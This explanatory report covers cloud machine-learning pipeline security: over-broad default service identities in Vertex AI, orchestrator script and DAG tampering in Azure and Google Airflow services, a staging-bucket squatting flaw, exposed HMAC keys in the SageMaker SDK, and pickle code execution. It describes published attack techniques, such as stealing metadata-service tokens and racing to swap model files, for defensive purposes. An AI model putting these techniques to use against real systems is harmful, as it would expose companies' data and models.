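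Tightening permissions in stages reduces the risk of a failed run. Acme can test the new role on a small sample of data and check that the job saves a model before using the role for the nightly run. Filieri and colleagues did something similar on the live chatbot. They replaced one part's permissions at a time, ran test scenarios, checked the logs for access errors and then restored the old permissions. Acme should also set a date for deleting the old role.

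Researchers can use templates instead of writing policies themselves. KodeKloud, a training company, describes SageMaker Role Manager, which has templates for training, inference and pipelines. Acme could build its own template that takes a data prefix, an output prefix, a key and an image repository, and creates a role for each new project. A permissions boundary would let researchers create these roles themselves while the security team limits the permissions the roles can have.

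For exploratory work, a separate account is often more practical than a narrow role. Researchers can have broad permissions in an account that contains no production data or deployment templates. Most companies already have the means to set one up. Datadog found that 96% of organizations use AWS Organizations, the service for managing several accounts. The separation helps less if researchers copy real customer data into the account, because every experiment there can then read it. Acme could give them synthetic or anonymized records, or put the sensitive dataset in its own account with a narrower role.

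The objection is therefore strongest for exploratory work and weakest for scheduled jobs like Acme's, which use the same few resources every night.

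## Google-managed identities behind Vertex AI jobs

Acme could narrow its training role because a SageMaker job request specifies the role. A request to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning service, can omit the identity, in which case Google uses one of its own service agents. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at two security companies tested what code running under Google-managed identities could access. In most tests, it could access every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google now calls the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in its documentation, but the studies use the older name.

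### Code in one project, permissions in another

A Google Cloud project is a container for resources and the permissions on them, roughly comparable to an AWS account. The customer's project holds the training data and the registry of finished models. The customer's code runs in a separate tenant project, which Google owns and dedicates to that customer's work.

The job in the tenant project runs under a service agent that has a role in the customer's project, so the job can fetch data from there. As on AWS, a job's access depends on the permissions of the identity it runs under, not those of whoever created the job, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*.

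But AWS also requires the creator to have permission to pass the role. On Vertex AI, a person who accepts the default identity needs only permission to create the job, but Google Cloud requires a second permission, actAs, from users who run a workload such as Ray under an account the customer created. The default therefore skips the kind of check Acme relied on to limit which role its scheduler could pass.

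### From creating a job to reading every bucket

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes two tests. The first needed only the aiplatform.customJobs.create permission. A custom job runs whatever container image the submitter specifies, so the researchers specified one that gave them control of the container. From inside it, they requested credentials from the metadata service and received those of the Custom Code Service Agent.

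This identity could create storage buckets in the customer's project and read, write to or delete any of them. It could also access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and list the project's service accounts, the identities that software uses. No permission check failed, because custom jobs are supposed to run the submitter's code and Google had granted the identity these permissions.

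Suppose the five-step example pipeline ran on Vertex AI, with its four stores as buckets in one project and preprocessing, training and evaluation as custom jobs. Those three steps need seven grants in total. If they ran as the default agent, they would have 24, plus access to every other bucket in the project.

The researchers also found the names of Google's internal image repositories in a start-up script on the machine. They downloaded images from these repositories that their original account could not open. Unit 42 could not work out how serious this was, because Google sets permissions on each repository separately.

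### How a read-only identity copied models

The second test began with a model instead of a job. An exported Vertex AI model includes a file that specifies the container image used to serve it. The researchers changed the image, imported the altered model and deployed it. In a real attack, the attacker would publish the altered model and wait for someone to deploy it, as in Aqua Security's SageMaker scenario.

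The model ran under a different Google-managed identity, in a tenant project used for serving predictions. Unit 42 tried to create, change and delete resources there, but every attempt failed. However, it could use the identity to list the project's three Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) and obtain credentials for them. Through the clusters, Unit 42 found container images of models that other teams had deployed from the same test project, and could download every image.

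When a customer fine-tunes a large language model, Vertex AI stores the result as an adapter, a set of additional weights that changes how the base model behaves. As an extra safeguard, the console's export button was disabled for these models. However, Google kept the files of deployed models, including adapters, in buckets in the tenant project, and the read-only identity could copy them.

Unit 42 matched ID numbers in the bucket paths to models in the customer's registry, which is good evidence that the files belonged to the customer. The test showed that an attacker could steal the weights, but not that anyone could recover the training data from them.

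Narrowing permissions in the customer's project would not have stopped this theft, because the copies and the identity that read them were both in Google's tenant project. The customer could still control who deployed models and which models shared a project. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy to projects that hold sensitive models, and testing outside models in a separate environment first.

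### Deployed agents and Ray clusters

Vertex AI also hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which functions, or tools, to call. They run under another default identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. In *Double Agents* (2026), Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that fetched this identity's credentials from the metadata service. The credentials let the researchers read every bucket in the customer's project.

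The token also carried OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a token can be used with. These scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. But a token also needs a matching permission to access a service, and the default identity had no permissions for those three. The researchers did not access anyone's mail or documents. If an administrator later granted such a permission by mistake, the scopes would not limit the damage.

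The same credentials gave access to private repositories that held Google's container images for the agent service, which ordinary user accounts could not access. Unit 42 also found the agent's code saved as a pickle file in the tenant project's buckets. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could replace that file to run code in the agent, but a separate flaw in Google's Vertex AI programming library exposed uploaded models to a similar swap.

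In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same default identity by changing an agent that someone else had deployed. They needed permission to update the agent. They hid their code in a currency-conversion tool, and it ran when someone used the tool. Deployment involves uploading the agent's code to a staging bucket, but Vertex AI accepted a public bucket from any account, so they needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

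Besides the buckets, they could read users' chat sessions and the agent's stored memories. The weakness resembles the one Grzelak found in SageMaker notebooks.

Their other finding concerned Ray, which Vertex AI offers as a managed service. The head node, the machine that coordinates a Ray cluster, ran under the Custom Code Service Agent, the same identity as in Unit 42's first test. A person with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open the cluster's page in the console and click a link to an interactive shell on the head node. The shell had root access, and so full control of the machine, which let the person take the agent's token from the metadata service.

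The agent's role includes permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but Shparaga and Hasson found that the stolen token's scopes blocked such requests. The token could still read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data, so a user with read-only access to Vertex AI could change the company's data.

All of these findings come from researchers' tests, not from real breaches, and both companies sell cloud-security products.

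### How Google responded

Unit 42 and SC Media reported that Google fixed both of the 2024 problems, but Unit 42 does not describe what Google changed. The Custom Code Service Agent still had broad access in July 2026. In its description of the agent's role, Google Cloud called permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" and said it "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery. The role included permission to create and delete buckets, write files and change the data in tables.

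After *Double Agents* was published, Google revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses and what they do. It also advised customers to bring their own service account, an identity they create with only the permissions an agent needs and use in place of the default. Google also changed how agents are deployed, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. That change did not remove the default identity's access to storage. In July 2026, Google still stated in its documentation that permission to create an agent implied read access to the files in the project's buckets.

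Unit 42 also asked whether someone with the stolen credentials could alter the production images that Vertex AI uses, which might have let an attacker plant code in other customers' agents. Google confirmed that its controls prevented the service agent from altering those images and could not be overridden. Unit 42 accepted this but does not report testing the controls itself. The proven harm on Google's side was therefore the exposure of private code and details about its internal systems.

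Google reportedly responded differently to XM Cyber's findings. Shparaga and Hasson write that Google described the services as "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

This answer resembles AWS's reply to Aqua Security. It is reasonable for custom jobs, because a service that runs customers' code has to give that code some identity. Its weakness is that an administrator has to read the description of a service agent's role to learn that permission to create jobs also gives access to data.

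The answer is much less convincing for the Viewer role. Administrators give people read-only roles to prevent them from changing anything, and they would not guess from the name that this one can give root access to a machine that can overwrite data.

It is unclear whether the route from the Viewer role still works. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (June 2026), only people with at least the platform's User role can access a cluster through its public endpoint. This restriction may not apply to the route XM Cyber's researchers used, because they followed a link in the console, while the endpoint is for connecting programs to the cluster. An administrator can check by signing in with a test account that has only the Viewer role and looking for the link. XM Cyber recommends giving permission to view these clusters only to people who need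 to use the machines.

### The defaults in 2026

Google's documentation from mid-2026 gives the following defaults.

| Workload | Default identity | Access to customer data | Can the customer use its own account instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom training job | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write storage and BigQuery | Yes, for each job |
| Ray cluster | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write storage and BigQuery | Yes, when creating the cluster |
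| Deployed AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read storage | Yes, when deploying the agent |
| Deployed custom model | A separate account that Google manages | Read the model's files | Yes, when deploying the model |
| Batch inference (predictions on a whole dataset at once) | Agent Platform Service Agent | Read and write storage and BigQuery | Not for access to storage and BigQuery |

These identities can reach more than Storage and BigQuery. The Custom Code Service Agent can also upload, delete and deploy models, so a compromised training job could put its own model into service without waiting for the deployment step. The Reasoning Engine Service Agent can fetch tokens for reading source-code repositories that the customer has linked to the project.

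The entry for deployed custom models looks like an improvement on what Unit 42 found in 2024, when the serving identity could read every deployed model. But Google Cloud says only that the account can read the model files made available to it, and that customers should not rely on it having any other permissions. This guidance covers the minimum access programmers can expect and does not guarantee that the account has no other permissions.

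### What a customer's own account changes

To replace the default, the customer creates a service account, grants it roles on particular resources and names it in the job request. The training container then runs under that account. If Acme moved its nightly job to Vertex AI, it could create an account that can only read the feature bucket and write to the model bucket. A malicious library could then misuse only those two buckets, as with Acme's narrowed role on AWS. In the five-step example, separate accounts for the three custom jobs would bring the 24 grants back to seven.

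A narrow account limits what a job's code can access, but it doesn't stop someone from submitting a job without that account. The default service agent keeps its role in the project, so if a person with permission to create custom jobs leaves the account out of the request, the job runs under the agent with access to every bucket. Acme would need to reserve that permission for its scheduler and a few trusted people, even if all its normal jobs used narrow accounts.

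The same gap can let a compromised workload regain broad access. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* (April 2026) says that a custom account for an AI agent probably needs the Vertex AI User role. If that role includes permission to create custom jobs, which an administrator should check, malicious code in the agent could start a job under the default identity and bypass the limits on the agent's account. A custom role without that permission would prevent this.

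Google Cloud lets the owner of a persistent resource, a set of machines that can run many jobs, require every workload on it to use a custom account. This requirement does not affect jobs that run elsewhere in the project.

A separate project gives broader protection, because a service agent's automatic permissions cover only the project it belongs to. According to Google Cloud, customers have to grant the agent an additional role before it can read a bucket in another project. Acme could keep its customer records in one project, run jobs in another, and grant access to the records only to the account of the job that needs them. A job that fell back on the default agent could not then read the records. Giving the service agent a role in the data project to fix an access error would remove this protection.

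Google Cloud also allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service. A team that gave every step its own account would reach that limit with four five-step pipelines if all the steps used the same service. It would then have to share accounts between steps or divide the pipelines among projects.

### What stays with Google's agents

Google's default identity pulls the container image even when a job has a custom account. The advantage is that the custom account needs no access to the image repository, whereas Acme's role on AWS needed it. Batch inference is more of a problem because the Agent Platform Service Agent reads and writes the data in storage and BigQuery even when the customer specifies a custom account. Restricting that account's permissions therefore does not restrict the service agent's access.

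Some setups also give Google's Agent Platform Service Agent power over the customer's service account. If the service account belongs to a different project from the training job, the customer has to let the agent create tokens for it. To use the service account for predictions, the customer has to make the agent an administrator of it. Training and prediction containers do not run under this agent by default, so a malicious library inside one cannot simply collect the agent's credentials from the metadata service. But the security of a service account with narrow permissions still depends on Google keeping the more powerful agent secure.

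For AI agents, Google now recommends the newer agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity instead of a shared service account. By default, the agent can use models and its own logs, sessions and memories, and the customer grants any further access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* (August 2026) describes tokens that are tied to a certificate and that Google rejects if they are used outside the agent's environment. This would stop an attacker from using a copied token on another machine, unless the customer had turned the protection off.

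A malicious tool running inside the agent could still use the agent's identity, so the agent's permissions would also have to be narrow. Custom training jobs still need a service account because they are not yet on Google Cloud's list of services that support agent identity.

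## Orchestrators that run scripts from shared storage

An orchestrator starts a pipeline's jobs in the right order. It reads a workflow definition that lists the steps and what each one depends on, then fetches the scripts and packages they need and starts each step under some identity.

That identity often has more permissions than the person who wrote the workflow file. If an orchestrator runs all five steps of the example pipeline under one identity, anyone who can edit the preprocessing script can use every permission the pipeline needs. Aqua Security's test code gained new permissions in a similar way, by altering Glue scripts.

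Security companies reported versions of this problem in three managed services in 2024 and 2025. They found all three in their own research, not in real breaches.

### Azure Machine Learning

When a team creates a workspace in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models, Azure also creates a storage account for the workspace's files. For each pipeline step, the account held a short script that read the step's settings and launched its code. In 2025, Orca Security reported that the service read these scripts from storage when a job ran. Anyone who could write to the account could change what the next job did.

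Orca tested this with a user who could read and write files in the storage account but had no other access. The user replaced the start-up script of a text-cleaning step from one of Microsoft's ready-made pipelines. At the next scheduled run, the new script fetched a secret from the workspace's vault and printed it in the job's log. The log was in the same storage account, so the user could read the secret there, and blocking the job's outbound internet traffic would not have prevented the theft.

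The script's other access depended on the compute instance, the machine that ran the job. In one test, Orca gave the machine a managed identity with administrator permissions on a vault outside the workspace, and the script read a secret from that vault too. In another, the script requested credentials without specifying an identity and received a token for the machine's owner. This worked because single sign-on was enabled by default. That person also had the Owner role for the whole Azure subscription, which is roughly comparable to an AWS account. The script used the token to give the same role to the user who had only storage access.

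Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behavior, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. Its documentation warns customers not to give anyone access to the account unless that person may also use the workspace's machines and identities. Microsoft (2023) had also decided that an earlier Orca report about Azure Functions did not describe a security issue, but it planned changes to make the service safer.

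Microsoft's position is reasonable for data inside the workspace, but less convincing for the single sign-on test, in which access to one storage account led to control of a subscription. An administrator who shares a storage account would not expect to also share a colleague's personal permissions.

Microsoft changed Azure Machine Learning, which, according to Orca, now runs jobs from a snapshot, a saved copy of a step's code. Editing the script in storage therefore no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. The code changes only when someone updates the step or registers it again. Microsoft also promised to disable single sign-on by default in a future version of its API. Administrators can turn off single sign-on themselves on existing machines.

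### Managed Airflow in Azure Data Factory

Apache Airflow is an open-source orchestrator whose workflows are defined in Python files. These workflows are called DAGs (directed acyclic graphs) because their steps never loop back. Azure Data Factory, Microsoft's service for moving data between systems, offers Airflow on a Kubernetes cluster that Microsoft manages.

Unit 42's *Dirty DAG*, published in December 2024, describes several ways to alter the DAG files. An attacker could use an identity with write access to the storage account that held the files, or a shared access signature, which is a token that gives its holder temporary access to particular files. The attacker could also change the files in a connected Git repository.

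The researchers tested the Git route, assuming an attacker had found leaked credentials. Airflow automatically imported and ran their DAG, which gave them control of a worker, a container that runs pipeline steps. Their user account inside the container had few permissions, but the container also held a token for a Kubernetes service account with full administrator rights over the cluster.

With that token, the researchers could read the cluster's secrets, including the password for Airflow's database and a key to the storage account that held the DAGs. They also took full control of one of the machines running the containers. Unit 42 says an attacker could then have collected credentials for the data sources connected to Airflow, such as storage accounts and SQL servers. Customers could not narrow the worker's permissions because Microsoft had locked the cluster's configuration.

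The researchers also reached Geneva, Microsoft's internal monitoring system. All the Airflow deployments logged in to it with the same certificate, which could be used to get credentials for writing to some of Microsoft's own storage and log streams. An attacker could have sent false logs to hide changes to the cluster.

According to Unit 42, Microsoft rated the vulnerabilities as low severity and replied that the problem was "isolated to the researcher's cluster alone." That is fair for the administrator rights, since each cluster served one customer, but an attacker could still have stolen that customer's data. Microsoft's reply does not address the Geneva finding, which involved a certificate shared across deployments. Unit 42 thanks Microsoft for helping to resolve the issues but does not say what Microsoft changed, so it is unclear whether workers still have administrator rights.

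### Google Cloud Composer

Cloud Composer is Google's managed version of Airflow. Google renamed it in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Service for Apache Airflow release notes*, but the research uses the older name.

Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) describes an attack that used the list of packages to install rather than a stored script. Someone with permission to update a Composer environment (one installation of Airflow) could add a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Composer then started a job in Cloud Build, Google's software build service, to install the package. Python packages can run scripts during installation, so the attacker's code ran inside the build.

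Composer automatically attached the project's default Cloud Build service account to the build, so the attacker did not need permission to use that account. The attacker's code could fetch the account's token from the metadata service. The account had permissions for builds, storage buckets and the registry that holds packages and container images. Tenable says an attacker could then have taken over the whole project, but does not describe the remaining steps.

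Google treated this as a flaw and fixed it. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Composer*, which rates the flaw as medium severity, Tenable reported it in October 2024, and new environments were installing packages under their own service accounts by the end of January 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Composer release notes* announced the same change for existing second-generation environments in April 2025. Third-generation environments already worked this way. Google told SC Media that it had seen no evidence of exploitation.

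In August 2026, the second-generation edition of Google Cloud's *Install Python dependencies* still described builds as using the default Cloud Build account. The page is probably out of date, because the release notes announce the change. An administrator can check which account a recent build used.

The environment's account also runs the DAGs, and it can be as powerful as the one it replaced. If nobody chose an account when creating the environment, Composer used the project's default Compute Engine account. Google Cloud says this account usually has the Editor role, which includes far more permissions than Composer needs. In April 2025, Google began requiring customers to choose an account for each new environment, but this did not affect existing environments.

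Google had already declined to block another way of gaining the permissions of the environment's account. In 2024, the security-testing company NetSPI found that a user with write access to an environment's storage bucket, but no Composer permissions, could add a DAG that would run automatically. NetSPI's *Filling up the DagBag* reports that Google classified this as intended behavior and clarified the warning in its documentation. Since the fix for Tenable's finding, an attacker can gain the account's permissions either by changing the package list or by writing to the bucket. Google makes customers responsible for controlling who can do either.

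### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how four remedies would affect the attacks that Orca, Unit 42 and Tenable described.

| Remedy | Azure Machine Learning: altered script | Data Factory: altered DAG | Composer: malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed snapshot | Protects jobs already scheduled | Delays the attack until the next import | No effect |
| Restrict write access to stored code | Prevents it | Prevents it if the Git repository is also protected | No effect, because the attacker changes a setting |
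| Use the submitter's permissions | Could make it worse | Depends on who submits the job | Limits the build to the attacker's own permissions |
| Use a narrow identity | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but customers could not set this | Limits the damage during installation |

A snapshot protects a job from later changes, but it also preserves any malicious code already there. In Data Factory, an altered DAG in the storage account ran only after the customer next imported the files. Orca still advises Azure Machine Learning customers to restrict write access, because an altered script could end up in future jobs. A team could also check each script against a separately stored digest of the reviewed version before registering it.

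The snapshot also needs protection. According to *Troubleshooting component code snapshot*, Azure Machine Learning packages a step's specification, main script and supporting files and uploads them to the workspace. Peck (2024), in *How to prevent that a new blob storage container is created*, explains that the service keeps code snapshots in a datastore, its connection to a storage location. An attacker who can write to that location may be able to alter the snapshot instead of the original script. Orca does not report testing this, but it recommends immutability policies for important scripts, which block changes even by people with write access. A team could apply the same protection to snapshots.

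Some code is never part of a job's snapshot. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how someone with excessive storage permissions can run code in other people's notebooks. Packages can also be a gap, because a script that installs the latest version of a package on every run can get different code even though the script itself has not changed.

Restricting write access prevents the attacker from altering the code. Google Cloud's *Security best practices* recommends that only administrators have access to a Composer environment's bucket. Finding everyone who can write to it is the hard part. NetSPI's test user had write access to every bucket in the project, including the one with the DAGs. Google's default agent for Vertex AI training jobs has the same access. If a project uses both services, a compromised training job running as that agent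 could add a DAG and gain the Composer environment's permissions. Google also warns that people who can write to the container image repositories that Airflow uses can have their own images run in the environment.

On Azure, a review of users and roles could miss people who hold a shared access signature. A team should therefore revoke a signature it no longer uses, or let it expire soon.

Google Cloud also advises teams to deploy DAGs through an automated process that includes a review, so that fewer people can change them directly. This makes the code repository the main target, as it was in Unit 42's test. The review helps only if every change to the branch that the orchestrator imports from requires another person's approval.

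Running a job with its submitter's permissions prevents people from gaining access by submitting jobs that run under a more powerful identity. Azure Machine Learning offers this option for serverless jobs, which run on machines that Microsoft manages, according to Microsoft's *Model training on serverless compute*. But the person who submits a job may not be the person who changed its code. In Orca's most damaging test, the altered script ran with the permissions of the machine's owner, who had far more access than the attacker. People also tend to have more permissions than any one job needs, and a nightly job may have to keep running after the person who scheduled it leaves the company.

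A platform can also check whether the submitter is allowed to use the job's identity. Google Cloud recommends an organization-wide policy that enforces this check when someone attaches a service account to a new Airflow environment. Like AWS's PassRole check, it does not cover later changes to the code, so anyone who can write to the bucket can still add a DAG.

Giving the build step its own account with few permissions would limit what a package's installation script can do. Under Google's fix, the build still shares an account with the DAGs, so the script can read any data the DAGs can. A dedicated build account would need little more than permission to download packages, save the finished container image and write logs. However, the image would still contain any malicious package, whose code could run again under the environment's account when a DAG used it.

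Teams also need to control which packages they install. According to Google Cloud's current *Install Python dependencies* page, third-generation environments can reach the public internet during installation by default, even if their network is otherwise private. Teams can block this access and install from a private repository that contains only versions they have checked.

Restricting the permissions of the environment's account limits the damage from malicious packages and altered DAGs. Google recommends using an account that the customer creates, with the Composer Worker role and only the extra permissions the DAGs need. However, this account needs the permissions required by every DAG that uses it. If Acme ran its nightly training job and its payroll reports in one environment under the same account, a malicious package in the training job could read payroll data. Separate environments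 with separate accounts would prevent this, but Acme would have to pay for and maintain two Airflow installations.

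## Model files swapped between upload and loading

*Pickle in the Middle*, a June 2026 study from Unit 42 (Hadad, 2026), describes a flaw in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, a library that customers use to send models to Google's service. An outsider with no access to a company's project could receive its model in a store the outsider owned, replace it, and have Google's servers run code hidden in the replacement. In the orchestrator attacks, by contrast, the altered files were in stores that the customer had chosen or the service had created for the customer.

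### A bucket that belonged to someone else

When a user uploads a model from their own machine, the library first copies the files to a staging bucket, a temporary store from which Vertex AI reads them. If the user did not choose a bucket, versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 built a name from the project's ID and the region. The library created a bucket with that name if none existed, and otherwise used the existing one without checking who owned it.

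Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, and project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first in their own project. They would then let any signed-in Google Cloud identity read and write there, so the victim's upload and Vertex AI's later read would succeed. Narrowing the roles in the victim's project would not have stopped the upload, because the permission was set on the attacker's bucket.

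The attacker still had to replace the model before Vertex AI read it. Hadad measured a window of about 2.5 seconds, too short to swap the file by hand, so the test used a small cloud program that starts automatically when a file arrives. The program detected the model 804 milliseconds after the upload and finished replacing it at 1,433 milliseconds. Vertex AI read the replacement about a second later, at 2,460 milliseconds. The model was only 601 bytes, and the times could differ for a model of several gigabytes.

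Even an attacker who lost this race could keep a copy of the victim's model, because the library had already sent it to them. If the attacker won, the hidden code ran only after the victim deployed the model and the serving container loaded the file. The code then sent the attacker a token for the serving identity, which could read other deployed models.

The attack worked only if the victim's default bucket did not yet exist in that region and the user left the bucket setting empty. A team using Vertex AI in a new region could easily meet both conditions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks using the flaw.

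Unit 42 reported the problem on March 5, 2026, and Google fixed it in two stages. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog*, version 1.144.0 (March 31) made the automatic names less predictable, and version 1.148.0 (April 15) added an ownership check to model uploads. The names now include a random value that an outsider cannot guess, and the ownership check protects the upload even if an attacker learns the name.

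Hadad tested only two versions, but the ones released between them and the first fix probably had the same flaw. Teams should update any version older than 1.148.0 and name their own staging bucket. The faulty code was in the library, so they have to update every copy, including those in notebooks, training pipelines and CI/CD systems, which automatically test, build and publish software.

Google had already fixed a similar flaw elsewhere in the library. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, versions from 1.133.0 onward fix predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for tracking training runs. Model uploads still had the problem in 1.139.0. Hadad found the upload flaw with the help of a large language model, which searched the code for places where a project's details determined which cloud resource the library used. Hadad says this kind of analysis used to take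 days. Attackers can search open-source libraries in the same way, so a company that fixes one predictable name should promptly look for others.

### Checking who owns the store

On AWS, a program can include the account number of a bucket's expected owner in its request to S3. According to AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition*, S3 refuses the request if a different account owns the bucket.

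This matters even for Acme's narrowed training role, because its policy identifies the output bucket only by name. If Acme deleted acme-models, someone else could create a bucket with that name and allow Acme's role to write to it, and the role's policy would still permit the upload. Acme's own scripts can prevent this by specifying the bucket's expected owner. When SageMaker copies files for the job, Acme can prevent it by adding a condition to the role's policy that limits the role to buckets in Acme's account.

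Since March 2026, AWS has also let customers create buckets with reserved names, which end with the customer's account number and region (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). No other account can create a bucket with that ending, even after the customer deletes the original (AWS, *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*), so a predictable name is harmless. However, new buckets still go into the shared namespace by default, so a company that wants the protection everywhere needs a policy that requires it.

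An ownership check only shows that the bucket belongs to the right account. It would not have stopped the attacker in Hawkins's test, who had write access to the victim's real bucket and replaced a model there. Detecting the replacement requires checking the file itself.

### Comparing digests

A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. A small change to the file produces a completely different digest. The digest of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a different file with the same digest by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could make.

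Suppose Acme wants to protect its churn model between training and deployment:

1. The training step computes the digest of the finished model on its own disk, before uploading anything.
2. It adds the digest to a separate record, along with the model's name and version. The training step can add entries to this record but cannot change old ones, and the deployment step can only read it.
3. The training step uploads the model to the bucket.
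4. The deployment step downloads the model to its own disk and computes the digest of that copy.
5. If the two digests match, it loads the copy. Otherwise it stops and alerts someone.

An attacker who can write to the bucket can replace the model but not the recorded digest, so the new model's digest won't match the recorded one. If Acme kept the digest in the same bucket, the attacker could replace both, because computing a digest needs no secret. The digest can be public, but nobody who can change the stored model should be able to change its recorded digest.

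The order of the steps also matters. In Unit 42's test, the attacker replaced the model within a second and a half of the upload. If the uploader had computed the digest from the bucket two seconds after uploading, it would have recorded the digest of the attacker's file. An attacker can also replace the file during deployment if the deployment step checks it in the bucket and then downloads it again to load it.

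On Vertex AI, the victim in Unit 42's test used one of Google's ready-made serving containers, which loaded the model without checking whether it had been changed. Customers who want a digest check immediately before loading would probably need to build their own container. That check would have stopped the hidden code from running, but the attacker would still have had a copy of the model. The ownership check prevents both the code execution and the theft because it stops the upload.

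A matching digest shows that the file has not changed since the training step recorded its digest. If an attacker had already compromised the training step, that step would record the digest of a malicious model, and the deployment step would accept the model.

### A check that depends on a secret key

A team that has nowhere separate to keep digests can use a secret key instead. A hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) combines the key and the file into a short value called a tag:

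tag = HMAC(key, file)

Inside, HMAC hashes the file together with one altered form of the key, then hashes the result together with another:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, K is the key padded to a standard length, m is the file, and a and b are fixed public values. The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end.

The uploader computes a tag from the model file and a secret key, and stores the tag next to the file. The loader, which has the same key, recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the stored one. An attacker without the key can replace both the file and the tag, but cannot produce a tag that matches the new file. They can still put back an older model with its own valid tag, so the uploader should include the version number in the data it tags, and the loader should know which version to expect.

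HMAC uses the same key to create and check tags, so any machine that can check a tag can also forge one. So can anyone who can read the key from that machine's settings. An attacker with the key can compute HMAC(key, malicious file), and the resulting tag will pass the loader's check.

AWS's SageMaker Python SDK, which lets people run a Python function as a SageMaker job, had this problem. It saves the function to S3 as a pickle and uses an HMAC tag to detect changes, but it put the HMAC key in the job's environment variables. *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that the DescribeTrainingJob request returned the key in readable form. Amazon supplied the entry's description.

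The DescribeTrainingJob permission only lets someone view information about a job, so an administrator might grant it to many people. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, someone with this permission and write access to the job's S3 output location could use a forged file to run code in the training environment or in the Python process of whoever retrieved the results.

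AWS announced two more exposed keys in the same library later that year.

| Flaw | Announced in 2026 | Requests that returned the key | What an attacker could forge | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1777 | February | DescribeTrainingJob | Functions and results of remote jobs | 2.256.0 and 3.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-8596 | May | DescribeModel, DescribeEndpointConfig, DescribeModelPackage | Models prepared for deployment | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
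| CVE-2026-83551 | September | DescribePipeline | Functions in pipeline steps | 2.256.0 and 3.11.0 |

In each case, an attacker needed permission to view something and to write to S3, neither of which sounds like permission to run code. For the May flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3059* states that a forged model would run with the SageMaker execution role's permissions.

AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) also describes a simpler mistake. The library's code for serving models with Triton, a program that answers prediction requests, loaded pickles without any checks. An attacker needed only write access to the model's location, not a key.

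Updating the library does not remove keys it has already stored. AWS tells customers to rebuild models made with the affected versions, because the key may remain in a model's settings until they do. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026), customers also have to update existing pipeline definitions. A team using version 3 that installed February's fix and did nothing else would still have had readable keys in its pipelines in September.

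The September fix for version 3 replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. The pipeline stores a public key that can check a function but cannot approve a new one, while the private key stays on the user's machine. This is better than hiding the shared key more carefully, since AWS had failed to keep that key private in three parts of the library.

### Why loading a pickle runs code

A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Many create simple things such as numbers and lists. Others import a function and call it with values from the file, which is necessary for rebuilding more complicated objects. An attacker can write a pickle that calls any function they choose, including one that runs commands on the machine. Joblib, which people often use to save models, builds on pickle and carries the same risk.

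A malicious pickle runs the attacker's function during loading, before the program can check what kind of object it has received. The program therefore has to check the file's digest or tag before loading it.

Pickle model files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). *PickleBall* (2025) reported that repositories containing only pickle models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

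Teams that have to accept pickles can use a restricted loader, which allows only certain functions, or a scanner, which looks for suspicious instructions before loading. Qin and colleagues explain that restricted loaders reject some harmless models, while scanners can miss attacks and raise false alarms. Both tools are useful for models from strangers, but comparing digests is more reliable for a model that Acme trained itself, because Acme knows exactly which file it should receive.

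### What weights-only formats leave open

It is safer to save only the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Hugging Face created the Safetensors format for this purpose. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file contains a short description and raw numbers, with no executable code. Loading a swapped file of this kind would not give an attacker control of the machine.

But the loader needs the code that defines the model's structure as well as the weights, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the team then has to trust that code. If the team downloads both from the same place, an attacker who controls it can change the code instead of the weights. In Aqua Security's SageMaker test, the malicious code was in an ordinary Python script that came with the model.

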